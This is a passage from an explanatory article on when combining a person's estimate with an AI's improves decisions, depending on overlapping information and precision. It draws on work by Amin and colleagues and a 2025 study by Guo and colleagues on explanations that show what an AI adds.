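Combining your estimate with the AI's is best in every row if you allow for the overlap, though you add very little to the strong AI. If you ignore the overlap, the weak AI makes your estimates slightly worse, the middle one improves them, and the strong one would do better without you. Good's theorem that free information can't hurt doesn't rule this out, because it assumes you draw the right conclusions from the information.

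Amin and colleagues work out when each arrangement is best for someone who ignores the overlap:

- If you have less than half of the AI's clues already, its advice always helps you. Once the AI is strong enough, though, it does better alone.
- If the overlap is more than half but below 1/2 + H/(2 × (P + H)), a weak AI makes you worse. Its advice helps only if A is above (P + H) × (2s − 1), and a strong enough AI again does better alone.
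- If the overlap is higher still, you should never combine your estimates. Whichever of you has the more precise information should decide alone.

When P and H are both 1, the limit in the second case is an overlap of 75%. At the table's overlap of 60%, the advice helps you if the AI's precision is above 0.4, and the AI does better alone if its precision is above about 1.2.

Amin and colleagues conclude that AI will eventually do better alone if it keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. That depends on how much information the AI can get. If it can't get your most important clues, such as how a patient looks and moves, it may run out of new information before it does better alone than the two of you do together. Amin and colleagues also assume that you know exactly how precise each source is, so their analysis leaves out people who generally trust the AI too much or too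 little.

One remedy is to show people what information the AI's prediction adds to their own. The 2025 paper by Guo and colleagues measures this as how much better the best use of both the AI's prediction and the person's decision would be than the best use of the person's decision alone. They built explanations that highlight the facts behind this gain. In their experiment, people who saw these alongside a standard explanation reduced their errors more than people who saw only the standard one. They also gained more from an AI that added more information to their own.

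You can try something similar with a chatbot by telling it what you have already read about the two medicines and asking what else its answer depends on. If it only repeats the warning from the leaflet you mentioned, its agreement doesn't count as a second opinion.
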